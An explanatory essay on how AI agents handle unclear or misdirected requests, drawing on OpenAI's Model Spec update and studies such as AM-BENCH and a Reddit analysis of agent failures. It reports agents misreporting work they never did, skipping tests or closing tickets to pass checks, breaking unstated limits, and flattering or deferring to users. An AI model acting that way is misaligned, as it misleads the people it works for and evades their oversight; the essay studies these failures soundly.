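OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values well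 enough to use good judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone intends. If the shop owner mentioned last week that they wanted fewer customers to leave, an agent could take that into account when they ask for a dashboard today.

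These values can favor different actions. Faithfulness to intent is a reason for the agent to bring up the phone calls, while respect for the owner's choice is a reason to build the dashboard they asked for. The agent could satisfy both by building the dashboard and mentioning the calls, but not by quietly delivering a list of phone numbers instead.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example of a misunderstanding in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI also wanted to avoid paternalism, so it made as many rules as it could into guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context alone.

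*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists two guidelines from an older version of the spec, headed "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". An agent applying guidelines like these could take a brisk, detailed request for a dashboard as a sign that the owner doesn't want a discussion.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The dashboard is a difficult case, because a sensible human assistant might build it without comment or raise the phone calls first.

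An agent could also encourage the owner to rely on it in ways they would not endorse, for example by suggesting another chart every time they open the dashboard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That rules out revenue as a motive for encouraging such reliance, but an agent built only to help might still suggest the extra charts.

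Rules like these describe what a company is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, which cited Reuters. The article compares the Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to guide its models.

### Taking the goal, the context or the limits out of a task

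*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with incomplete instructions. It adapts 48 practical computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting folder permissions, and has seven versions of each. One version has full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the limits are either ambiguous or missing. Context is what the agent needs to know to do the job, such as which records to use, and limits are things it must not do.

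| Task and what changed | Full instructions | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file (goal) | Count the lines and submit the number | "Pick a suitable summary" | Gives the file's location but no goal |
| Writing a sales report (context) | Names the source to trust and explains how to submit the report | Refers to the "available task sources" | Leaves out the source and how to submit |
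| Scheduling a meeting (limits) | Forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets | Forbids only clearly secret material | Has no ban, and suggests using any validation material that seems useful |

The researchers tested five AI models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the developer of GLM. They ran each model in four harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and manage the information it receives. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version three times, with a five-minute limit, for a total of 20,160 runs.

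| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a stated goal, agents rarely completed the task but mostly stayed within the limits. Without stated limits, they completed it as often as they did with full instructions, but all of the roughly 2,230 completed runs broke at least one limit. Missing context also made the work more expensive, probably because agents had to search for and compare possible sources.

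The scoring was stricter than it looks, because the researchers judged every version against the original full instructions. An agent that responded to "Pick a suitable summary" with a sensible paragraph failed because the hidden goal was a line count. An agent that opened a validation packet also failed, even when its instructions had encouraged it to use such material. The scores therefore show how much a user can lose by leaving something out of the instructions, but they are weak evidence of how willing agents are to disobey.

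The researchers also looked more closely at the GLM-5.3 model in OpenAI's Codex harness. They had given the agent some tools that served goals other than the intended one. It used one of these in about 5% of runs with full instructions and 73% of runs with an ambiguous goal. Some of this was probably exploration, because the agent still completed the intended task in 17 of those 59 runs. In the rest, it may have settled on a nearby goal, run out of time or stopped for some other reason.

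### When agents ask questions

When something was ambiguous or missing, agents asked the user about it in only about 14% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. All four ran the same models, so the same model may ask more or fewer questions when a user switches to different software.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under full instructions, and left the other runs unchanged. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes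 that the user supplies everything the agent lacked, and it ignores any limit the agent broke before asking.

A question can turn a failure into a success only in the run where the agent asks it, so the estimated gain of 24 percentage points means that agents asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal. The researchers report that agents rarely asked about unclear limits, probably because an agent without a goal gets stuck, while one that doesn't know about a limit can continue without noticing it.

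The two OpenAI models tested, both versions of GPT-5.6, came out before the October Spec, and stronger models have appeared since. Those may guess ambiguous goals more accurately, but they still can't read a limit that nobody has written down.

### Unclear requests and misdirected ones

A request is unclear if an agent cannot tell from it what the user wants done. It is misdirected if it is clear but carrying it out would not serve the user's purpose. Suppose the shop owner wants fewer customers to leave and already knows who has left, but not why.

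| Request | Clear? | Well directed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me with my customers." | No | Impossible to tell |
| "List everyone who stopped ordering after a late delivery, with their phone numbers." | Yes | Yes, if the owner plans to ring them |
| "Build a dashboard of customers with no order in 90 days, using the sales records, and update it every morning." | Yes | Probably not |

The third request states a goal, a source and a schedule. In a test like AM-Bench, an agent that built this dashboard correctly would earn full marks. Asking which colours to use or how many months to show would clarify the request further but wouldn't help the owner keep customers.

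The third request is misdirected because of the owner's purpose, not the wording. Another shop owner might send the same words because a lender has asked for monthly figures on lost customers, and the dashboard would then be what they need. An agent can tell the two owners apart only if it knows what the dashboard is for, from an earlier conversation or by asking.

Most existing tests concern unclear or incomplete instructions. Huang and colleagues compare their test with several others, including UnderSpecBench, which makes an instruction's intent, target or scope less certain. Another, AppWorld-UL, also tests whether agents tell the user when a task is infeasible and seek approval when they need it. The dashboard is feasible, so a good score on any of these tests would be weak evidence that an agent would question it.

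The results for missing limits suggest that agents often would not ask when a request and its purpose differ. An agent that asks mainly when it is stuck is unlikely to ask about a request it can easily carry out. But this inference comes from a different problem, and an agent that knows the owner's purpose has a clue that the agents without stated limits did not have.

### When the agent changes the goal as well

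Even when a user asks for the right thing, the agent may deliver something else. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent handling a task in a way they had not expected or wanted. They sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 kinds. They left out cases where an agent lacked the ability to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

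Three of the 23 kinds are especially relevant to changed goals.

| What the agent does | Share of reported failures | An example from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports actions it never took | 10.3% | It claimed to have updated 15 files, but had not properly updated one of them |
| Hands the work back before it is done | 4.5% | None quoted |
| Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% | It marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed |

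In the support-ticket case, the user had measured the agent on how quickly it resolved tickets. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Both agents pursued the measure instead of the purpose behind it, much as people do in Nguyen's examples of value capture.

A user can replace their goal with a measure before the agent makes a substitution of its own. Suppose the shop owner wants to keep customers and, as a measure of that, asks an agent to reduce the number who haven't ordered in 90 days. The agent could do this by deleting inactive accounts from the records. If the owner checks only the number, they will think the work has succeeded. Even if they check how the agent lowered it and find the deleted accounts, they may correct only that and keep judging the shop by the same number.

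Stopping early does less harm if the agent discloses it. If an agent reads only one of two years of complaint emails and tells the owner, the owner can ask for the rest. If it reports having read both years, the owner may draw conclusions about a year of emails that nobody has examined.

### What 73 users noticed

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate tasks to agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read short scenarios based on the posts, covering five of the 23 kinds of failure. They reported whether they had experienced each kind, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

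The agent behaviors that participants rated as more severe were generally the ones they considered harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Misreporting its own actions was one of the agent behaviors they considered both severe and hard to notice. They rated stopping early as much less severe, at 2.35 out of 5.

Participants may have judged some failures to be severe because they would be hard to notice. The ratings also partly reflect imagination, since the person had experienced that kind of failure in only 187 of the 365 ratings. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had not. Someone who has caught an agent misreporting its work knows that it can be caught, but may not know how many other cases they missed.

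Before reading any scenarios, participants tried to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the researchers' definition, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After participants read the scenarios, each kind was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Asking users what has gone wrong without giving examples will therefore miss many kinds of failure.

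### Why shares of posts are not rates of failure

Agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of the failures people described on Reddit. The share of all tasks is unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks people delegated without posting about them. The 4,367 posts describing failures make up about 3% of the 163,487 posts, but this is not a failure rate, because the remaining posts are not a record of successful tasks.

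The shares also don't show which failures are the most common. Suppose agents get stuck in a loop in 100 tasks and misreport their work in 400 others. Every user notices the loops, but only one in ten notices the misreporting. If a tenth of the users who notice a failure post about it, there will be 10 posts about loops and 4 about misreporting, even though misreporting is four times as common.

| | Times it happens | Times a user notices | Posts |
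|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a loop | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Misreported work | 400 | 40 | 4 |

Loops account for 71% of the posts but only 20% of the failures. Posts will tend to undercount the least noticeable failures, which worried the survey participants most.

The share of survey respondents who had experienced each kind of failure was almost unrelated to that failure's share on Reddit.

| What the agent does | Share of reported failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
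|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Gives in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters the user or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

People may not bother to post about flattery because it is so familiar. The survey doesn't measure failure rates either, because it counts someone who has seen a failure once the same as someone who sees it every day. The figure of 4 in 17 for work that passes the check but misses the point could mean that such failures are uncommon, or that users seldom discover them. The participants were also experienced users who do a lot of coding, as were many of the people posting on Reddit.

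The 15 in 17 figure for giving in to the user is the most relevant of these findings to misdirected requests. An agent that defers to a user's opinion despite the evidence may also defer to a poorly chosen goal. However, the category covers all kinds of deference, and the survey did not measure how often it involved the purpose of a task.

### Regretting a task that the agent did well

Users can also be unhappy with an agent that competently did what they asked. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks the researchers had set. After each one they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

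| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

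The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when describing the most confusing or risky part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

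The assignment check had higher stakes than the email, but the students didn't much want the agent to ask first. They could look at its answer before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else and they could not recall it. Pochampally and colleagues think this difference explains the result, but acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways.

The evidence that students felt regret is weaker than the evidence that they wanted to be asked. The researchers inferred regret from written comments, and their question about what was confusing or risky encouraged students to mention worries. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the discomfort may have come from its quality. No students used a version of the agent that paused before sending, so the study did not test whether a preview would remove the discomfort.

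Wheeler and colleagues' participants seldom mentioned approving an AI's work, perhaps because people think of it only after an agent has acted without asking. When the Virginia Tech students chose from a list of safeguards at the end of their study, 15 of the 20 wanted better previews. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them. OpenAI's October update revised its guidance on how models should control and communicate such side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

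The email request was clear and complete, but the students still wanted a chance to stop the agent. They objected to how it acted. They had no reason to question whether emailing the professor was worthwhile, because the researchers had chosen the task.

A preview would help the shop owner less, because they would see an accurate dashboard and approve it. The dashboard also resembles the tasks for which the students least wanted the agent to ask first, since it stays inside the shop and the owner can delete it. The owner can't recover the afternoon they might have spent phoning customers, but an agent that asked permission only before irreversible actions would probably not take that loss into account.

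## How an agent could point out the mismatch

To warn the shop owner about the dashboard, an agent would have to send a flag, which is a message that the task as given may not serve the user's goal. The agent would first have to infer what the owner is probably trying to achieve and compare that with the task. It would then have to decide whether to raise the issue, choose when and how to do so, and act on the owner's answer.

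### Working out what the dashboard is for

The owner might want the dashboard to help keep customers, to satisfy a lender or just to answer a question they're curious about. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that lists the intentions a user might have, gives each a weight and revises the weights as the conversation goes on. It would give more weight to keeping customers if the owner had complained last week about losing regulars, and more to satisfying the lender if the owner wanted the loan number at the top of the page.

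An agent can easily mistake what it finds for what the user wants. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds a larger size in stock, which does not mean the customer wants to exchange for it. The paper's agent therefore stores the user's words, which it cannot rewrite, separately from its search results. In the shop, two years of tidy sales records give the agent something to analyse, but they are not evidence that the owner wants an analysis.

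An agent that reads the owner's emails and old conversations can make better guesses about the goal, but this reduces privacy because the agent will also handle customers' complaints, the owner's finances and anything else in those messages. The owner could instead write down two or three goals for the agent to keep, or the agent could ask about the purpose of this one request.

The agent can compare the goal with the task by working out what the owner would learn from the finished dashboard. Knowing who has left is enough if the owner only needs figures for a lender, but an owner who wants to keep customers also needs to know why they leave, and sales records rarely contain the reason.

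In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether agents cope with a similar mismatch called the XY problem, in which someone asks about their attempted solution instead of their actual problem. For example, a driver bothered by a rattling engine asks how to fit a louder stereo. The researchers took tasks from six existing tests and added a confident but wrong suggestion to each, leaving the original task in place. They ran five models on each test, and performance fell in 29 of the 30 model-test pairs, in the worst case from 67.4% to 36.0%.

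In customer-service tasks, the agents recognised the problem in their private reasoning in about 92% of sessions on average. But the three Gemini models didn't tell the user in 23% to 34% of the cases where they had recognised it. Adding a general warning about the XY problem to the agent's instructions helped more on some tasks than others. For the newest Gemini model tested, the warning cut the loss from 26.5% to 7.3% in customer service, but only from 10.5% to 9.3% on one set of coding tasks.

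The dashboard case is harder in one respect, because the owner's request contains only the attempted solution, whereas Wu and colleagues' agents could see both the real task and the bad suggestion. Stronger models have appeared since and may be better at guessing the real task, but they would still have to mention it to the owner.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for deciding whether to speak. It was used in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. In practice, it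 did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones, and acted at high ones.

The same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose a right guess about what would serve the owner is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −6, and a question costs 1. Let p be the agent's confidence that the dashboard is what the owner needs. Then

value of building straight away = 10 × p − 6 × (1 − p)

value of asking first = 10 − 1 = 9.

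The second line assumes that the owner's answer always leads to the right work. The two values are equal when p is 15/16, so the agent should ask when its confidence is below about 94%. In general, the agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the loss from interrupting the owner. Here, a wrong guess leaves the owner 16 worse off than a right one, and an interruption leaves the owner 1 worse off, so the agent should ask when 16 × (1 − p) is more than 1.

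The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Situation | What asking saves if the guess is wrong | Cost of the question | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| The owner is busy serving a customer | 16 | 4 | 75% |
| Only half of the owners who should change course would do so when asked | 8 on average | 1 | 88% |
| The owner would spot a wrong guess and correct it cheaply | 2 | 1 | 50% |

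Recent papers build on the same idea. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of communicating. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a wider rule, under which an answer that would change nothing has no value. For example, an agent gains nothing by asking its owner to choose between blue and green charts when either would do.

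REVOIR makes this calculation by simulating how the user might answer and what it would then do. In tests on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the assistant after it had acted, and REVOIR often calculated that a question would bring no further benefit.

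The dashboard is easy to delete, but the user first has to notice that something is wrong, and nothing about an accurate dashboard prompts a correction.

### When most flags are false alarms

Even an agent that is good at spotting misdirected requests can be wrong most of the time when it flags one. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, of which 5% are misdirected. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag 40 requests correctly and 95 incorrectly.

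| | Misdirected | Well directed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. Well-directed requests far outnumber misdirected ones, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the misdirected ones.

The flags could still be worth sending. At the values above, each correct flag saves 16 if the owner acts on it, and every flag costs 1, so 135 flags cost 135 and could save up to 640. The savings exceed the cost if owners act on more than about 21% of the correct flags. But people who are used to false alarms may stop reading them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites research in which developers who received code suggestions too aggressively often dismissed them unread.

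Catching more of the misdirected requests would barely increase the share of flags that are right, to 34% if the agent caught all 50. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% of well-directed requests would instead increase it to 68%. The agent could do this by learning more about users' goals, with the loss of privacy already described, or by speaking only when it is more confident. If it caught half of the misdirected requests and wrongly flagged 1% of well-directed ones, about 72% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 25 misdirected requests instead of 10.

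Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask is another way to protect users' attention. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They counted each question as 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. When they limited agents to between one and three questions per task, the total fell by 36% to 73%, while agents scored 86% to 94% as high as they did with unlimited questions. An agent that also checked each question against a memory of earlier answers reduced the total by a further 13%, with little loss of score.

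An AI model scored how much effort the questions took. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and had a view on which took more effort, they agreed with the model's scores 75% of the time. No real customers answered the questions, so the study can't show when people would become annoyed or stop reading.

A strict limit on questions could also keep the agent from asking the one that matters most to the shop owner. Zhang and colleagues count a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the user can supply it and the task requires it. "What is the dashboard for?" meets the first three conditions. It fails the last if the task is just to build a dashboard, since an agent can do that without knowing the purpose. An agent allowed only one question might therefore ask about the date range instead.

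### Choosing the moment and the words

When an email appeared, LookOut waited before interrupting. Horvitz measured how long people spent reading before they opened the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. The program used this finding to decide how long to wait.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a field study of professional programmers, also found that timing mattered. Over five working days, an assistant offered unprompted suggestions for improving code. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that appeared when they committed, or recorded, a finished piece of work. They opened 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request to the AI. Of the 39 that appeared just after they had turned down an AI edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

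Active users fell from 18 to 8 during the study, so people who disliked the interruptions may have left. Opening an offer also doesn't mean it was useful, and only 27% of the 15 people who completed the final survey considered the suggestions reliable. The assistant commented on the quality of code and never on whether the code was worth writing. Still, the pattern suggests that people are more open to comments just after finishing something than just after saying no.

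There are two natural times to point out the mismatch, when the shop owner sends the request and when the agent delivers the dashboard. Speaking up at the start would save an hour of work, but mostly the agent's. The owner's real loss is the afternoon they would later spend adjusting charts, and the agent could still prevent that by speaking up on delivery. By then, however, the owner has an attractive dashboard and may be reluctant to put it aside. The agent could also ask at the start and begin building while it waits, so that an owner who ignores the question loses almost nothing.

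The wording affects what the owner thinks about.

| What the agent could write | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Should the chart cover 12 months or 24?" | Improves the dashboard without raising its purpose |
| "Are you sure you want a dashboard?" | Expresses doubt but gives the owner no reason for it |
| "Wouldn't it be better to phone these customers?" | Pushes the agent's own solution, which may be wrong |
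| "This will show who left but not why. What will you use it for?" | Names the gap and lets the owner supply the purpose |

The last version takes more effort to answer than a yes-or-no question, which is one drawback of not suggesting an answer to the owner.

### Acting on the answer

If the owner says a lender wants the figures, the agent should build the dashboard and remember the reason so that it doesn't ask again next month. If the owner says they want fewer customers to leave, the agent could offer to read the complaint emails or list the customers who left recently, with their phone numbers, and still build the dashboard if the owner wants it.

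A person who tells an agent their goals has not given it permission to do whatever would serve those goals. In the framework of *Proactive Service Agents*, only a verified act of consent or its withdrawal changes what the agent may do. For example, if the agent learns that a business owner wants to retain customers, it still needs the owner's consent before emailing them all a discount.

The owner may also reply "just build it", or not reply at all. LookOut disappeared when a user said "no" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and left. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who makes an occasional suggestion and notices when the user is too busy to respond.

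Some people will find even one question presumptuous, because the owner knows the shop better than the agent does and may have been thinking about those phone calls for months. Whether the question is paternalistic depends largely on what the agent does if the owner ignores it. An agent that refuses to build the dashboard until the owner justifies it puts its judgement above the owner's, while one that asks once and then does the work leaves the decision to the owner.

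LookOut's users could also set how confident the program had to be before it asked or acted, and an agent could offer a similar setting for flags. An owner who dreads the phone calls might well turn flags off, which may be a mistake but is the owner's decision.

### What people have tested and what they have proposed

A flag can take several forms besides a single message.

| Design | What the shop owner would see | Evidence |
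|---|---|---|
| Questions before work | A question about what the dashboard is for | Experiments on creative tasks |
| Objections to the plan | Reasons why the dashboard might not help | An experiment with design students |
| Editable display of intent | The agent's understanding of the goal, which the owner can correct | User studies in slide and graphic design |
| Rough draft or test run | A sketch of the dashboard, or a working version for one month | Proposal |
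| Note on delivery | A line about what the dashboard leaves out | Proposal |
| Periodic review | A list of recent delegated work beside the owner's goals | Proposal |

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026), the largest of these experiments, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In the question-led group, the AI offered facts and analogies, then asked questions to help participants develop an idea. In the model-led group, it rewrote the participant's idea, which they could then edit. Other groups received suggestions, used an ordinary chatbot or worked without AI. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas.

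| Average | Quality of ideas | Difference from the group's other ideas | Sense of ownership, out of 7 | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Questions and rewriting both produced better ideas than working without AI. Rewriting had the highest average quality and took the least effort, so someone who only wants a good idea could reasonably prefer it. But it made people's ideas more alike. When Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations from each AI group, 90% of the people whose ideas the AI had rewritten simply accepted the new version.

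A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, confirmed that questions raised quality and gave people a stronger sense of ownership than rewriting did. Ideas were again more varied after questions than after a single rewrite, but not significantly more varied than after several rounds of AI rewriting.

These results are relevant to the worry that an agent will steer users towards its own guess. If the agent replaces the dashboard with a plan for phone calls, the owner may accept that plan as readily as the dashboard. A question leaves more of the thinking to the owner, but it is not neutral, since the question-led AI also supplied ideas. The researchers had also set the aim, so participants had no reason to reconsider it.

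Questions can also frustrate people. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes two tools that held back direct answers and required users to contribute their own thoughts before they got more help. Participants often paused to consider their own views, but the design may clash with people's expectation that an AI will just answer.

### An agent that argues back

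In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) came closer to testing whether an agent can change someone's aim. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first attempt, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 followed written advice on considering people who might object, and 15 received objections from a deliberately adversarial agent. All 45 students then revised their designs.

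The agent raised specific objections. When one student wanted a chatbot to resolve every question online, for example, the agent pointed out that older residents might not use smartphones or computers. The student then changed the design so that the chatbot would take down the details and pass the conversation to the city's call centre.

Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.93 ideas, compared with 1.60 for those given written advice and 0.53 for those who reviewed their work alone. The difference between the agent and the written advice was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come from considering objections in any form. Both groups also said they had reconsidered what makes a design effective more than the students working alone did. But all three groups reported little change in how they framed the design goal. The objections mostly helped students find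 better ways to reach a goal they already had or that the brief had given them.

If the same happened in the shop, the owner might respond to an objection by adding a late-deliveries column to the dashboard. That could be an improvement, and perhaps all the owner needs, but it would not bring back the phone calls. However, the students had only about 15 minutes with the agent and up to 25 to revise their work, and people may need longer to change their minds about a goal.

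The students labelled the agent's objections as they worked. About half of the labels were "useful" and about a quarter "not useful", and one student was discouraged because the agent had criticised everything. Students could also mark parts of the design that they didn't want the agent to challenge, and 11 of the 15 did so. This option is a practical answer to the charge of paternalism, but a shop owner could use it to stop the agent from questioning the choice of a dashboard, which is the choice that most needs reconsidering.

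### Showing the agent's guess

An agent can also display what it thinks the user wants and let them correct it. *Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for making presentations that uses small editable labels, each holding one part of the user's intention, such as a topic or an image to include. The twelve people who tried it felt more in control than with existing AI slide tools, and said that its suggested labels helped them work out what they wanted.

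*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also includes the reasons that connect one choice to another. The tool uses a short brief and some reference images to infer the design the user has in mind, then draws it as a graph. For example, the graph might show a playful mood leading to bright colours, and the colours to a cartoon style. Users can change one item alone or let the change spread to everything connected to it. In two user studies, people rated the graphs highly for matching their intentions and reported greater control.

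The shop owner would benefit if the agent had to write down how "build a dashboard" connects to "lose fewer customers". The best reason it could offer might be "shows who has left", and the owner could see how weak that is. An ordinary request doesn't spell out the connection, so the owner can't check it.

A display also shows users the agent's guess at their goal before they have stated it themselves, and people often accept what they see first. An owner who reads "Goal: understand customer data" might think that sounds about right. Neither study tested whether the display changed what people wanted. A safer version might leave the top-level goal blank for the owner to fill in.

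### Drafts, notes and reviews

Petridis and colleagues asked their participants what an ideal AI colleague would do with a long project, and one wanted it to stop and ask, "what is it you really want?" The researchers suggest that an agent could help people answer by showing them a rough draft or a test run before it does the full job. For a literature review, a rough draft might be a list of themes or a single finished paragraph. A test run would go through every stage with only a few papers, which might reveal that the agent can't open an important archive. The researchers have not built or tested either design.

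Both rely on people finding it easier to recognise a problem than to foresee it. A test run on one month's sales might show the shop owner seven names, most of them familiar, and leave the owner wondering what to do next. But it could also start a conversation about the layout. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the agent comment on its draft with doubts and alternatives, so that users don't fixate on the first version.

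A simpler option is for the agent to include a note when it delivers the finished dashboard: "This shows who left and what they bought, but not why. I have not read the complaint emails." The note barely interrupts the owner, who is already looking at the work. It is also true whatever the dashboard is for, so the agent avoids much of the false-alarm problem and needs to know less about the owner's affairs.

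Any piece of work leaves out countless things, so the agent needs some idea of the goal to pick the one worth mentioning. If every result came with the same kind of note, owners would probably learn to skip it. A constant "Verify" label did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

Some problems don't show up in any single request. In the ten-hour example, flagging any one of the five agent tasks would have seemed like a false alarm, although together they crowded out the interviews. An agent could catch this, while interrupting the owner only once a month, with a review that compared the work it had done and the hours the owner had spent on it with the goals the owner had written down at the start of the month.

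The owner would have to write those goals and the agent would have to keep them word for word, because a summary based on recent requests would simply match the work the owner had already requested. The owner might have changed their mind for good reasons since writing the goals, so during the review the agent could ask whether the owner would still want the interviews if they took no more effort than the dashboard, and let the owner cross out the goal if not.
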